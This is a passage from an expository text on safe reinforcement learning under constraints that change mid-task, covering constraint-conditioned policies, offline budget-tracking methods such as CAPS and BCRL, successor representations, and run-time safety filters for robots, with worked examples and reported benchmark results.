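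## Policies that take the constraint as an input

A robot needs a policy that receives a description of the current constraint along with the state in order to act on an announced closure. Researchers call this a constraint-conditioned policy. A single network then replaces many separate policies, and a new constraint can change the robot's behavior at the next time step without changing the network's weights.

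If only the cost limit changes, one number is enough to describe the constraint. Describing a newly forbidden area takes more information, such as a map or a new cost function.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

Suppose a warehouse robot works in episodes of 1,000 steps, and each step in which it blocks an aisle has a cost of 1. The warehouse allows a total cost of 25 in every episode. The robot's remaining budget $b_t$ starts at the cost limit $d$, and each step's cost reduces it:

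$$b_0 = d, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t.$$

If the limit changes from $d$ to $d'$ partway through, the budget shifts by the difference:

$$b_\tau \leftarrow b_\tau + (d' - d).$$

By step 400, the robot has used 12 units. The table shows what happens if the warehouse keeps the limit at 25 or lowers it at that step, assuming the robot can finish the episode without using any more units if it has to.

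| Limit from step 400 | Budget left | Per remaining step | Unavoidable overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 | −2 | None | 2 |

The overrun can be larger if some future cost is inevitable. If outcomes are certain, the unavoidable overrun is $\max(0,\ U(s_\tau) - b_\tau)$, where $U(s_\tau)$ is the least cost that any policy could achieve from the state at onset. A robot deep in a crowded aisle that cannot leave for less than 4 units will exceed even the limit of 15 by 1 unit.

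Because the robot's state includes its remaining budget, it doesn't need to be told separately that the limit was cut. Suppose that at step 400 one robot has spent 12 units when its limit drops from 25 to 15, and another has spent 22 units of an unchanged limit of 25. Both have 3 units left. If they are also in the same place, they face the same decisions for the rest of the episode, so a policy that handles one case well also handles the other.

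Many algorithms discount future costs. The budget update then becomes $b_{t+1} = (b_t - c_t)/\gamma$, so an unspent budget grows. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a remaining budget of 3 becomes 8.2 after 100 steps without cost. This is correct if the constraint applies to a discounted total, but wrong for a battery or a legal allowance, which does not grow when nobody uses it.

### One network for many limits

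The obvious way to train a constraint-conditioned policy is to add the limit to the state and run an ordinary Lagrangian method at a few chosen limits. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that this works poorly with so few limits. Their alternative, CCPO, uses experience collected at a few limits to estimate what would happen at the others.

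#### Estimating values at unfamiliar limits

Many algorithms learn a *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward or cost after a given action in a given state. CCPO needs one Q-function for reward and one for cost, and both depend on the limit $d$. It assumes that each can be split into two parts:

$$Q(s,a\mid d) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(d).$$

Here $\psi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, and $z(d)$ is a list of weights that depends only on the limit $d$. If $\psi = (2,\ 0.5)$ for some action and $z(d) = (1,\ d)$, the predicted value is 12 at a limit of 20 and 22 at a limit of 40. The same formula gives 17 at a limit of 30, even though no agent has trained at that limit.

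In their analysis, Yao and colleagues assume that each weight in $z(d)$ is approximately a polynomial in $d$. Under this assumption, if the training limits are evenly spaced over the range of interest, the estimation error has an upper bound that shrinks as the number of training limits grows. The same expression bounds how far the policy's cost can exceed a limit it was not trained on.

The corridor with the spill shows what the assumption leaves out. The best average return there is $5 + d/2$ for limits $d$ up to 6, and it stays at 8 for higher limits because they no longer restrict the robot. A smooth curve can only approximate the kink at 6. A quadratic fitted to the exact returns at limits of 2, 6 and 10 predicts 7.25 at a limit of 4, where the true value is 7. At a limit of 0, stricter than any in training, it predicts 4.25 instead of 5, an error three times as large.

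#### Updating the policy

CCPO then improves the policy in two alternating steps. In the first, it calculates a better set of action probabilities for each limit:

$$q(a\mid s,d)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s,d)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid d)-\lambda_d\,Q_c(s,a\mid d)}{\eta_d}\right).$$

Actions become more likely if their predicted reward $Q_r$ is high and less likely if their predicted cost $Q_c$ is high. The multiplier $\lambda_d$ sets how much predicted cost counts against an action, as in Lagrangian training, but each limit has its own multiplier. The number $\eta_d$ keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. CCPO finds both numbers by solving a convex optimization problem, which computers can do reliably.

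In the corridor, going straight has a return of 8 and a cost of 6, while the side passage has a return of 5 and no cost. If the old policy chooses each with equal probability and $\eta_d$ is fixed at 1, the formula gives the following results.

| Limit on average cost | Price $\lambda_d$ | Chance of going straight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1/6 |

The hospital's ordinary policy failed in the case shown in the last row, where it kept going straight a third of the time. When the policy takes the limit as an input, the same value estimates give the right probabilities for every limit in the table.

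The second step uses ordinary supervised learning to train a single network to reproduce these probabilities for all the sampled limits. Because a formula gives these probabilities, the training can include limits at which no agent has collected experience.

#### How well it followed unfamiliar limits

Yao and colleagues tested five simulated robot tasks. In the "circle" tasks, a robot earns reward for driving around a circle that is partly outside a permitted area. In the "run" tasks, it earns reward for speed but incurs cost if it goes too fast or crosses a boundary. Agents collected experience at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60. The researchers then tested the policies at 13 limits from 10 to 70. Each policy received its limit at the start of the episode, and neither the limit nor the dynamics changed afterward.

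The table shows the average cost above the limit. The "blended" agents combine the actions of two policies trained separately, with either PPO or the related algorithm TRPO, at the nearest limits.

| Task | CCPO | Limit added to the state (SAC) | Blended (PPO) | Blended (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car, circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone, circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
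| Drone, run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant, run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the smallest excess in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, the ant task, a blend of two TRPO policies was much safer and earned only about 5% less reward. When the researchers gave the TRPO blend six training limits instead of three, its average excess was still 12.49, compared with 0.69 for CCPO, but that comparison leaves out the ant task.

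Most of the safety gain came from the value estimates. Removing the split into $\psi$ and $z$ raised the excess from 0.32 to 8.67 in the drone circle task and from 3.13 to 10.66 in the ant task. Replacing the policy update had a smaller effect on safety but lowered reward in every task.

#### Changing the limit of a running policy

CCPO's input is the cost limit for a whole episode, not the amount still allowed, so the policy can exceed a limit that changes partway through. Suppose the warehouse robot uses such a policy and spreads its cost evenly. At step 400 it has accumulated 12 units, and an engineer changes the input from 25 to 15. The policy now accumulates 15 units per 1,000 steps, so it adds 9 over the remaining 600 steps and finishes at 21, which is 6 above the new limit.

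To finish at 15, the engineer would have to enter 5, because a limit of 5 over a whole episode allows 0.005 units per step. A moderate cut late in an episode can therefore require stricter behavior than any limit used in training. The episodes in the CCPO experiments differ from the warehouse example, but the difficulty is general. Those experiments did not test limits below 10.

### Policies trained on recorded data

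In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and outcomes instead of by trial and error, which suits tasks where mistakes are dangerous. Several offline methods let the user choose the cost limit after training, and some recalculate at every step what the remaining budget allows.

#### Planning within a new budget

An advertising platform places ads for many clients, who set and change their budgets in real time. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) address this by planning. They train a diffusion model, a network that produces new examples by gradually removing noise, to generate whole sequences of states and actions like those in the recorded data.

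Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a sequence $x$ in the recorded data, $R(x)$ its total reward and $C(x)$ its total cost. The researchers prove that, under a budget $b$, the best distribution of sequences has the form

$$q_b(x)\ \propto\ \begin{cases} p(x)\,e^{\alpha R(x)} & \text{if } C(x)\le b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the data contain three equally common delivery routes, with returns of 8, 6 and 5 and costs of 6, 2 and 0. With a budget of 2 and $\alpha = 1$, the first route has probability zero, the second 73% and the third 27%. If the budget falls to 1, only the third route remains possible. The model of the data stays the same, so the new budget can take effect the next time the agent plans.

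In theory this keeps every run within the budget, but only if enough of the recorded sequences fit within it. The theorem requires their share to be at least $e^{-\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ sets how far the plans may depart from the data. At $\epsilon = 3$, the required share is about 5%, and a sharp cut in the budget can push the actual share below that.

Chance events cause another problem. If a robot sometimes slips, the planner may favor a recorded run in which it happened not to slip, but the robot can still slip when it follows the same plan. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is exact only when outcomes are certain. They report good results compared with earlier offline methods, in simulation and in a large advertising application.

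#### Switching between policies

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler approach called CAPS. In its basic version, training produces two policies, one that maximizes reward and one that minimizes cost. At each step, both propose an action. The agent adds the cost already incurred to the predicted future cost of each proposal, and rules out any proposal whose total exceeds the limit. It then takes the remaining proposal with the highest predicted reward, or, if none remains, the one with the lower predicted cost.

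In the warehouse example, the robot has incurred 12 units of cost by step 400. The first policy proposes a fast route, after which the robot could finish the episode with a further cost of 5. The second proposes a careful route, after which it could finish with a further cost of 1.

| Limit | Fast route, total 17 | Careful route, total 13 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Allowed | Allowed | Fast |
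| 15 | Ruled out | Allowed | Careful |
| 10 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Careful, because it costs less |

The rule responds within one step when the limit is cut, and it specifies what to do when the new limit cannot be met. In the last row, the robot finishes 3 units over the limit. If the careful route adds the fewest units of any available route, no other policy could have exceeded the limit by less.

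Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound that makes this more precise. Let $C_t$ be the cost incurred before step $t$ and $T$ the length of the episode. If the agent's cost predictions are perfect, its expected future cost is at most

$$\max\{U(s_t),\ d - C_t\} + (T-t)\,\varepsilon.$$

The bound holds for any state, any time step and any amount already spent, so it also applies from the moment a limit changes. The number $\varepsilon$ measures the effect of chance as the largest possible difference in $U$ between two states that could follow the same action. If each action has only one possible outcome, $\varepsilon$ is zero. In that case, when the agent cannot meet the new limit, its future cost is exactly $U(s_t)$, so it incurs no avoidable violation.

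Even a little randomness weakens the bound quickly. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 600 steps remain, the last term adds 6 units, twice what the warehouse robot has left after its budget is cut to 15.

The practical version also falls short of the theory. The proof assumes that one of the two policies truly minimizes cost, but Chemingui and colleagues let the policies share most of a network because this improved the overall results. In one task with a simulated car, the cost-minimizing policy had a cost near zero when trained separately and about 20 when it shared a network. The shared version earned more reward, which helps in ordinary episodes. But when a cut leaves the agent only a few units of allowed cost, it needs the more cautious policy that was trained separately.

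CAPS was tested on DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data from 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. The limit did not change during an episode. The better of two versions of CAPS met the limit on average in 34 tasks. The constrained decision transformer (CDT), an earlier method that predicts the next action from a sequence of past events, did so in 19. Each task's result was averaged over three limits, so a policy could exceed one of them and still pass.

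Strict limits were much harder to meet. The table shows in how many of the 38 tasks each method stayed within the limit. The higher limit in each pair applies to tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer version of Safety Gym.

| Limits | CAPS | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 or 20 | 28 | 16 |
| 20 or 40 | 33 | 20 |
| 40 or 80 | 33 | 25 |

This matters when a limit falls during an episode, because the agent then has to work with whatever is left after acting under the old limit. The warehouse robot's limit of 3 units is stricter than any in the table.

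#### Tracking a budget when outcomes are random

Subtracting each cost from the budget can lead an agent to spend too much when outcomes are random and the limit applies to average cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) explains why and offers a correction.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 2 and takes an action that costs nothing. The action leads with equal probability to a good state, where the agent can finish at no cost, or a bad state, where finishing costs at least 4. The lowest expected cost is 2, so the action fits the budget. With exact tracking, the agent's remaining budget is 2 in either state. It may use those 2 units in the good state but still incurs a cost of at least 4 in the bad one, so its average cost can reach 3.

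Their method, BCRL, uses a different update. Write $Q^*_C(s,a)$ for the least expected future cost after action $a$:

$$b_{t+1} = U(s_{t+1}) + \frac{b_t - Q^*_C(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

After each step, the agent receives the least budget it needs in its new state, plus any slack it had before.

| State reached | Least future cost | Spending with exact tracking | Spending with the BCRL update |
|---|---|---|---|
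| Good | 0 | Up to 2 | 0 |
| Bad | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | Up to 3 | 2 |

When outcomes are certain, the two updates are identical.

At each step, the BCRL agent considers only actions with $Q^*_C(s,a) \le b$ and chooses among them to maximize reward. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if the agent starts in a state where the budget is at least $U(s)$, its expected future cost never exceeds its current budget. An engineer could therefore set a new budget in the middle of an episode, and the guarantee would hold from then on if the new budget is large enough. If it is too small, no action qualifies and the theory does not cover what the agent should do, whereas CAPS has a rule for that case.

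The guarantee also covers only average cost. In the bad state above, the agent's budget rises from 2 to 4. This is reasonable if the warehouse's limit applies to the average over many episodes, but a battery with 2 units of charge does not gain 2 more when the robot is unlucky. An agent with a fixed allowance needs to track exactly how much remains and choose actions that stay within it in every outcome.

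#### How the offline methods compare

In *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) take another approach to offline training with many limits. Value estimates can be badly wrong for actions that do not appear in the data. The researchers' method, CCAC, models which states and actions go with which limit, and uses that model to restrain both the value estimates and the policy. They report that CCAC significantly outperforms existing methods on DSRL.

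Brahmanage and Kumar reran these methods on the 38 DSRL tasks and reached a different conclusion about CCAC. Their comparison also includes LSPC, which first learns a generative model of the data. In each cell of the table, the first number is a scaled reward and the second is cost divided by the limit, so a second number above 1 means the method exceeded the limit on average.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium, 21 tasks | Bullet, 8 tasks | Driving, 9 tasks |
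|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

BCRL stayed within the limit on average in all 38 tasks. Among methods that met the limit, it also had the highest average reward in each group, although its lead over CAPS was very small in the first two groups.

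The results of such comparisons depend heavily on who runs them. Chemingui and colleagues measured CDT's average cost on the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks at 1.66 times the limit, while the later rerun measured 1.06. CCAC's poor results also come from a rerun by researchers with a competing method, and may partly reflect the settings they used.

A test with ship traffic is closer to practical use. Brahmanage and Kumar trained agents on about two years of recorded voyages in the Singapore Strait, then had each agent steer one simulated ship while the others repeated their historical paths. An agent incurred a cost for coming within 555 metres of another ship. The BCRL agent came that close in 26% of test voyages and reached its destination in 88%. The human captains had come that close in 30%, but the difference could be due to chance because there were only 300 test voyages. CAPS came that close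 in fewer voyages (23%) but also reached its destination in fewer (73%). CCAC came that close in the fewest (11%) but never reached its destination.

In the main experiments on CCPO, CAPS and BCRL, each limit applies unchanged for the whole episode. The budgets that BCRL tracks change during an episode, but only as the agent uses them up. The experiments show how well one policy can follow many limits, but not how it responds when a limit suddenly changes.

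### When the cost function changes

When metres seven to nine have just closed, a robot's policy needs information about which states now have a cost, which the remaining budget doesn't provide. One way to provide it is to represent where the robot will go separately from the cost of each place.

A *successor representation* records how often an agent expects to visit each state in the future. For a policy $\pi$, it is

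$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The expected future cost of an action is then the number of visits to each state multiplied by the cost there:

$$K^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\,c(s').$$

If the cost function changes, the agent can insert the new costs and recalculate $K$ immediately, without relearning the environment's dynamics.

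Suppose the hospital robot is at metre six. If it goes straight, its expected number of visits to each of metres 7 to 12 is one, and its remaining return is 20 − 6 = 14. It could instead turn into a second side passage, which takes nine steps, for a return of 20 − 9 = 11. When metres 7 to 9 close, the expected cost of going straight rises from 0 to 3, while the expected cost of the side passage stays at 0. The robot has this information before it reaches the closed floor.

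Whether the robot turns depends on the weight $\lambda$ that it gives to cost. At $\lambda = 2$, going straight scores 14 − 2 × 3 = 8, so the robot takes the side passage. If it still uses $\lambda = 0.5$, which balanced the two routes around the spill, going straight scores 12.5, and the robot drives onto the closed floor even though it has predicted the violation correctly. A new cost function may therefore require a new $\lambda$.

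The prediction also assumes that the robot will follow its old policy after the next action. Suppose a door at metre 7 would let the robot leave the corridor after one metre of closed floor. If the old policy never used that door, the successor representation still predicts three metres of closed floor for going straight.

Storing successor representations for several policies reduces this problem. If one stored policy uses the door, the robot can compare all the policies under the new cost function and choose the action that scores best under any of them. This extends policy switching from new limits to new forbidden areas. It helps only if the behavior of at least one stored policy suits the new rule.

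#### Refitting the cost weights

Large environments have too many states to list, so SafeDSR, the method in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, describes each state and action with 128 numbers called features. One network predicts the features that the agent will encounter, and the cost of a state is a weighted sum of its features. When the cost function changes, the agent has to learn only 128 new weights.

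Someone still has to supply examples of the new costs. The agent can collect them itself only by entering the forbidden area. But if the hospital announces the closure on a map, engineers can label stored positions as open or closed and refit the weights without any violations.

The researchers trained SafeDSR to cross a room around a diamond-shaped area in which every step had a cost. They then replaced the diamond with a large square, or reversed the map so that the diamond became free and most of the permitted floor had a cost. The rules of movement stayed the same. The researchers made these changes between phases of training, not during an episode, and adapted the agent in three stages. They refitted the reward and cost weights, then adjusted the penalty on cost, and finally retrained every part of the agent for 100,000 updates.

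With the square, refitting the weights was enough to change the agent's path. With the reversed map, the agent also found acceptable routes, although it had learned to avoid the places it now had to cross. The results are mainly drawings of paths, which show that the agent adapted but make it hard to judge how reliably.

Full retraining helped agents whose features were pretrained on random positions from the whole room, but sometimes harmed agents without this pretraining. The researchers suspect that the latter lacked useful features for areas the old constraint had kept them out of. This suggests that, in general, an agent that obeys one constraint well learns little about the areas it rules out, and a new constraint may send the agent there.

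Even without a change, the method had mixed results against other algorithms. The figures below show how many times each agent reached the goal within a cost limit of 5 during 500,000 training steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Environment | SafeDSR | Same approach, ordinary Q-function | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 3,807 | 8,139 | 1,094 |
| Two rooms | 2,147 | 469 | 5 |
| Three rooms | 645 | 3 | 0.1 |

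SafeDSR did much better with several rooms, but with one room it did worse than the most similar method. The researchers tuned SafeDSR for this environment but ran the PPO algorithm with default settings. SafeDSR was also unreliable with three rooms, the hardest case. Its average cost at the end of training was 26, more than five times the limit, mainly because a few runs went badly wrong. Successor representations also become harder to learn as environments grow more complex, because a weighted sum of features may no longer describe the costs.

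### Practising the switch

A constraint-conditioned policy usually trains with one constraint per episode. It may follow a limit of 15 perfectly when an episode starts with that limit, but its training has not included episodes where the limit falls from 25 to 15 partway through. This is the main objection to relying on such policies when rules change during a task.

Switching to a new constraint mid-episode poses no problem in principle if the state contains everything relevant, including the constraint. But ordinary training may never have put the agent in its current situation under the new constraint, and the relay tests showed that an agent can fail badly in states its own training never reached.

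The warehouse robot shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that training episodes have limits between 10 and 70 and that the agent uses its budget evenly. At step 400, it typically has 60% of its limit left, so it trains with 6 to 42 units at that point. A cut in the limit from 25 to 15 leaves it with 3 units, which is below this range.

Different ways of training cover this situation to different degrees.

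| Training | Budgets the agent practises with at step 400 | Does it learn that cuts can happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Same limit of 25 in every episode | About 15 | No |
| New limit from 10 to 70 in each episode | About 6 to 42 | No |
| New budget for each recorded step | Any achievable budget | No |
| Limit changes at a random step | Whatever the cuts leave | Yes |

BCRL uses the third approach. For each recorded step, Brahmanage and Kumar draw a budget at random between the lowest expected cost and a maximum, and train the agent as if it had that budget. The agent can practise with 3 units left at step 400 even if that never happened in a recorded episode. Small budgets may still be scarce. If costs are at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum as they define it is 100. When the lowest expected cost is zero, only 3% of the draws are then 3 or less.

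#### Random onsets

The most direct reply to the objection is to change the constraint partway through training episodes. The training program picks a random step and a new constraint, updates the agent's input at that step, and calculates costs under the new constraint from then on. Some episodes should keep the same constraint throughout, so that the agent also learns to handle that case.

When a constraint appears only once per episode, the agent gets little practice with the critical moments just afterward. A simulator that saves its state can return to the same moment 20 times and impose a different constraint each time, so the agent gets 20 onsets while driving to that point only once.

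Unlike the other approaches in the table, random onsets also teach the agent to prepare. Suppose the warehouse robot has spent 15 units early in an episode with a limit of 25, and that the limit may later fall to 15. It can spend another unit now to gain 4 units of reward, or save it and gain 3 later if no cut comes. If each unit of overrun counts as a loss of 10, and a cut has probability $p$, spending now is better when

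$$4 - 10p > 3(1-p), \quad \text{or } p < 14\%.$$

An agent trained without cuts behaves as though $p$ were zero and always spends the unit. An agent trained with a cut in every second episode saves it, even in a warehouse where cuts are rare. Designers who don't know the real frequency may prefer random budgets, which teach the agent how to respond to a cut without teaching it to expect one.

#### How much practice is necessary?

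Researchers could measure what random onsets add by training three policies for the same number of steps: one with a fixed constraint, one with a new constraint in each episode, and one with constraints that change at random steps. They would then freeze all three policies, impose the same sudden constraints on each, including some of sizes not seen in training, and compare the avoidable violation. The experiments on CCPO, CAPS and BCRL do not include this comparison.

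Related tests give mixed evidence. The ultracold atom agent practised only one condition per episode and could still cope with a sudden jump. But in the maze experiments by Suau and colleagues, agents learned to ignore information that had become redundant.

The type of input may explain part of the difference. A remaining budget changes whenever the agent incurs a cost, so training favors a policy that keeps checking it. If the closures on a map never change, training does not favor checking the map again after the robot has chosen its route. Random onsets therefore probably matter more for new forbidden areas than for new cost limits, though this is a prediction, not a measured result.

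## Safety filters whose constraint can be replaced at run time

A constraint-conditioned policy must be trained with the constraints it will meet, but a *safety filter* avoids this by checking the policy's output separately at run time. The filter passes a proposed action if the agent could still comply with the constraint afterward, and otherwise replaces it. When a new constraint takes effect, engineers change the constraint in the filter and leave the trained policy unchanged.

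### How a filter decides

Many filters use a *safety value* $V(s,c)$, which measures how close the agent would come to violating constraint $c$ if it did its best to comply from state $s$ onward. Let $g(s,c)$ be the agent's current distance from a violation, which is negative during one. If outcomes are certain, the safety value satisfies

$$V(s,c) = \min\Bigl\{g(s,c),\ \max_a V(s'_a,c)\Bigr\},$$

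where $s'_a$ is the state that follows action $a$. The states where $V$ is zero or more form the viability kernel. With $m$ for a safety margin, the filter executes

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(s'_{\text{task}},c) > m,\\ \arg\max_a V(s'_a,c) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the hospital robot driving straight at closed floor, $V$ is the distance to that floor minus the stopping distance. At 2 m/s the stopping distance is 2 m, so if the closed floor is 6 m ahead, $V$ is 4 m.

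If $V$ is zero or more, the equation implies that some action leads to a state where $V$ is at least as high. The filter can therefore keep the agent compliant indefinitely, but only while $c$ stays the same. At onset $c$ becomes $c'$, and the guarantee does not apply if $V(s,c')$ is negative, which it may be no matter how high $V(s,c)$ was.

The next table shows what happens to the robot at 2 m/s, first with a filter that has the new $V$ immediately and then with one that needs half a second to obtain it.

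| Floor closes at | $V$ at onset | Closed floor covered, no delay | With 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m ahead | 2 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2.5 m ahead | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.5 m ahead | −0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |

In the last row, the earlier braking example, the filter still helps because braking has the highest $V$. But $V$ measures only the worst moment of a violation, so the filter does not always minimize the total cost.

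The margin covers errors in the model. If the robot brakes at only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop, and a filter that waits until $V$ reaches zero brakes 0.5 m too late. A margin of 0.5 m prevents this. Some filters instead calculate $V$ for the worst disturbance, such as wind or slipping tires, within a stated range.

### Looking up a value computed beforehand

Calculating $V$ from scratch can take much longer than an emergency allows. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) do most of the computation in advance. They describe the possible changes with a few numbers, add those numbers to the state as constant components, and train one neural network to estimate $V$ for every combination. At run time, a change requires a single query to the network.

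Their clearest example of a sudden change is a simulated chase. Two vehicles travel at 0.75 m/s, and the one in front must reach a goal without letting the pursuer come within 0.25 m. An engine fault then cuts its maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second until the fault is repaired. The filter receives the new turning rate immediately. The fault changes the dynamics but not the required distance.

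At onset, the vehicle was in a state from which the pursuer could force a collision. With the updated filter, the vehicle turned away immediately and narrowly stayed clear until the repair. With the old filter, whose $V$ still marked the state as safe, it kept heading for its goal and collided. A negative $V$ therefore does not make a violation certain, and a fast update can help even after the guarantee has lapsed. In this case, the calculation assumed that the reduced turning rate would last, but the repair came in time.

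This is a single pair of runs, and Borquez and colleagues report no violation rates or measured query times, although they describe the update as real-time. They also train a network for three vehicles that must keep certain distances from each other. Nine numbers describe the vehicles and three describe the required distances, so this network covers a change in the constraint itself. They show how the unsafe region grows with the required distances, but do not change those distances during a run.

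Training for the chase took 75 minutes on one graphics card, about as long as training for a single fixed turning rate. But designers have to foresee the kind of change and describe it with numbers. Two numbers can describe a closed stretch of corridor, but not the rule about a nurse's approval. The network's estimates also have no formal guarantee.

### Updating the filter from a spoken rule

In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) let a person add a constraint by speaking to the robot, for example "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, a network that relates text to images, draws a box around the matching objects in the robot's camera image. The software uses depth measurements to convert the box into an area of floor, which it adds to the forbidden states. It then recalculates $V$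 starting from the previous solution, which saves time because a new forbidden area usually changes $V$ in only part of the state space.

In one of their tests, a simulated robot crosses a living room at up to 1 m/s and is told 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run to avoid a floor mat and weights. The command adds a constraint but does not change the dynamics. Recalculating $V$ took 3 seconds.

The filtered robot avoided the area when the command came early enough for the update to finish. When the command came at 12 seconds, the robot did not avoid the area completely, and the filter chose actions to get it out as quickly as possible. A planner without the filter failed even when it received the same command at 9 seconds. It slowed down but could not turn fast enough.

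At full speed the robot travels 3 m during the update. The simulated robot could not stop completely, but if it had slowed to its minimum speed of 0.1 m/s as soon as it received the command, it would have moved only 0.3 m while waiting for the new $V$. Some of the violation at 12 seconds may therefore have been avoidable. The experiment does not separate avoidable violations from unavoidable ones, and it reports paths through one room instead of violation rates.

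In the main experiments, the command came at the start. In two simulated homes, the filter with the spoken constraint was the only one of four methods to avoid both the ordinary obstacles and the area specified in the command. It overrode the planner 24% of the time in one home and 62% in the other. On a real wheeled robot, the filtered run went around an area marked with caution tape and took 26.2 seconds, while a planner that had no information about the tape drove through the area and arrived in 17.6 seconds.

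The filter can enforce only the area that the vision-language model finds. When the command mentioned the "floor mat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size. When it mentioned the "exercise station", the area was 4.04 times too large and covered most of the room. If the area is too small, the robot can violate the rule while $V$ is still positive, and if it is too large, it may block the only route. The update only adds areas, so reopening a stretch of floor would need a separate procedure.

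### Showing the filter what to avoid

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify unwanted outcomes that are hard to mark on a floor plan by supplying a picture, such as a photograph of objects lying in the wrong part of a table. The filter uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after each action. A second network measures how similar the current scene is to the picture, and the filter treats scenes above a similarity threshold as violations.

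The threshold comes from labelled image pairs. For a real robot arm, the researchers set it so that the filter should recognize at least 90% of the scenes that a person would count as the same failure. The 90% figure holds on average, and only if new scenes resemble the labelled ones. It covers only the similarity measure, so errors in $V$ can still cause violations.

During training, any image in the data can serve as the thing to avoid, so the filter is trained on many constraints and needs no further training for a new image. To measure any loss in performance from this flexibility, Agrawal and colleagues simulated a car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and must stay at least 0.5 m from the position shown in the image. They started the car from 250 states in which compliance was possible and used the filter's own safe policy to control it.

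| Filter's input | Trained for one constraint | Trained for any constraint |
|---|---|---|
| True position and heading | 96.0% safe | 98.8% safe |
| Camera images | 90.8% safe | 92.4% safe |

The flexible filters did no worse than the specialized ones. But the image-based filter still failed in 19 of 250 runs (7.6%), and all of these failures were avoidable because the car started inside the viability kernel.

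The arm's task was to sweep small objects across a table. The researchers replayed 30 recorded movements that pushed objects toward a forbidden region, this time with the filter on. The objects came too close to the region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. A set of three filters, each specialized for one region, did not recognize a new region between two of those regions.

In these tests the picture stays the same throughout each run, and the paper doesn't report how long it takes to switch to another one. The method also assumes that the picture resembles the world model's training images. A user can choose which outcome to forbid from those in the training images, but forbidding an outcome that is absent from them remains an open problem.

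### Late corrections and stalled tasks

Filters are practical because a hospital can impose one new rule on robots with different policies without retraining any of them. If the constraint is a map, an engineer can also read exactly what it forbids. However, the filter must be given the constraint, unlike shields that try to infer hidden changes.

The main drawback is that the policy does not receive the new constraint. Suppose the floor closes 6 m ahead of the delivery robot, and a side passage branches off after 3 m. The filter does not need to intervene yet, so the robot drives past the side passage at 2 m/s. With 2 m left, the filter brakes as hard as it can. The robot stops at the boundary without breaking the rule, but it never delivers the medicine, because its policy keeps outputting a command to go forward and the filter keeps replacing it with a command to stand still.

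Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, address this by planning among the safe actions. Dyna-Q is an algorithm that learns a table of action values along with a model of its environment. Their shield (another name for a filter) checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next $N$ steps. If not, the shield copies the part of the table near the current state and simulates many moves from that state, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one. It uses the simulated rewards to update the copy, but not the original table, and picks an action with a high value in the copy.

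The researchers trained an agent on a small grid and then put four new obstacles across its usual path. The obstacles were there from the first step of each test. The shield accounted for them, but the agent's learned values did not. Without a shield, the agent hit an obstacle. The table gives averages over several starting cells.

| Method | Steps taken ÷ fewest possible | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
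| Shield that only stops the agent | Never arrives | – |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | Never arrives | – |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| Dyna-Q retrained with the obstacles | 1.00 | 0.72 |

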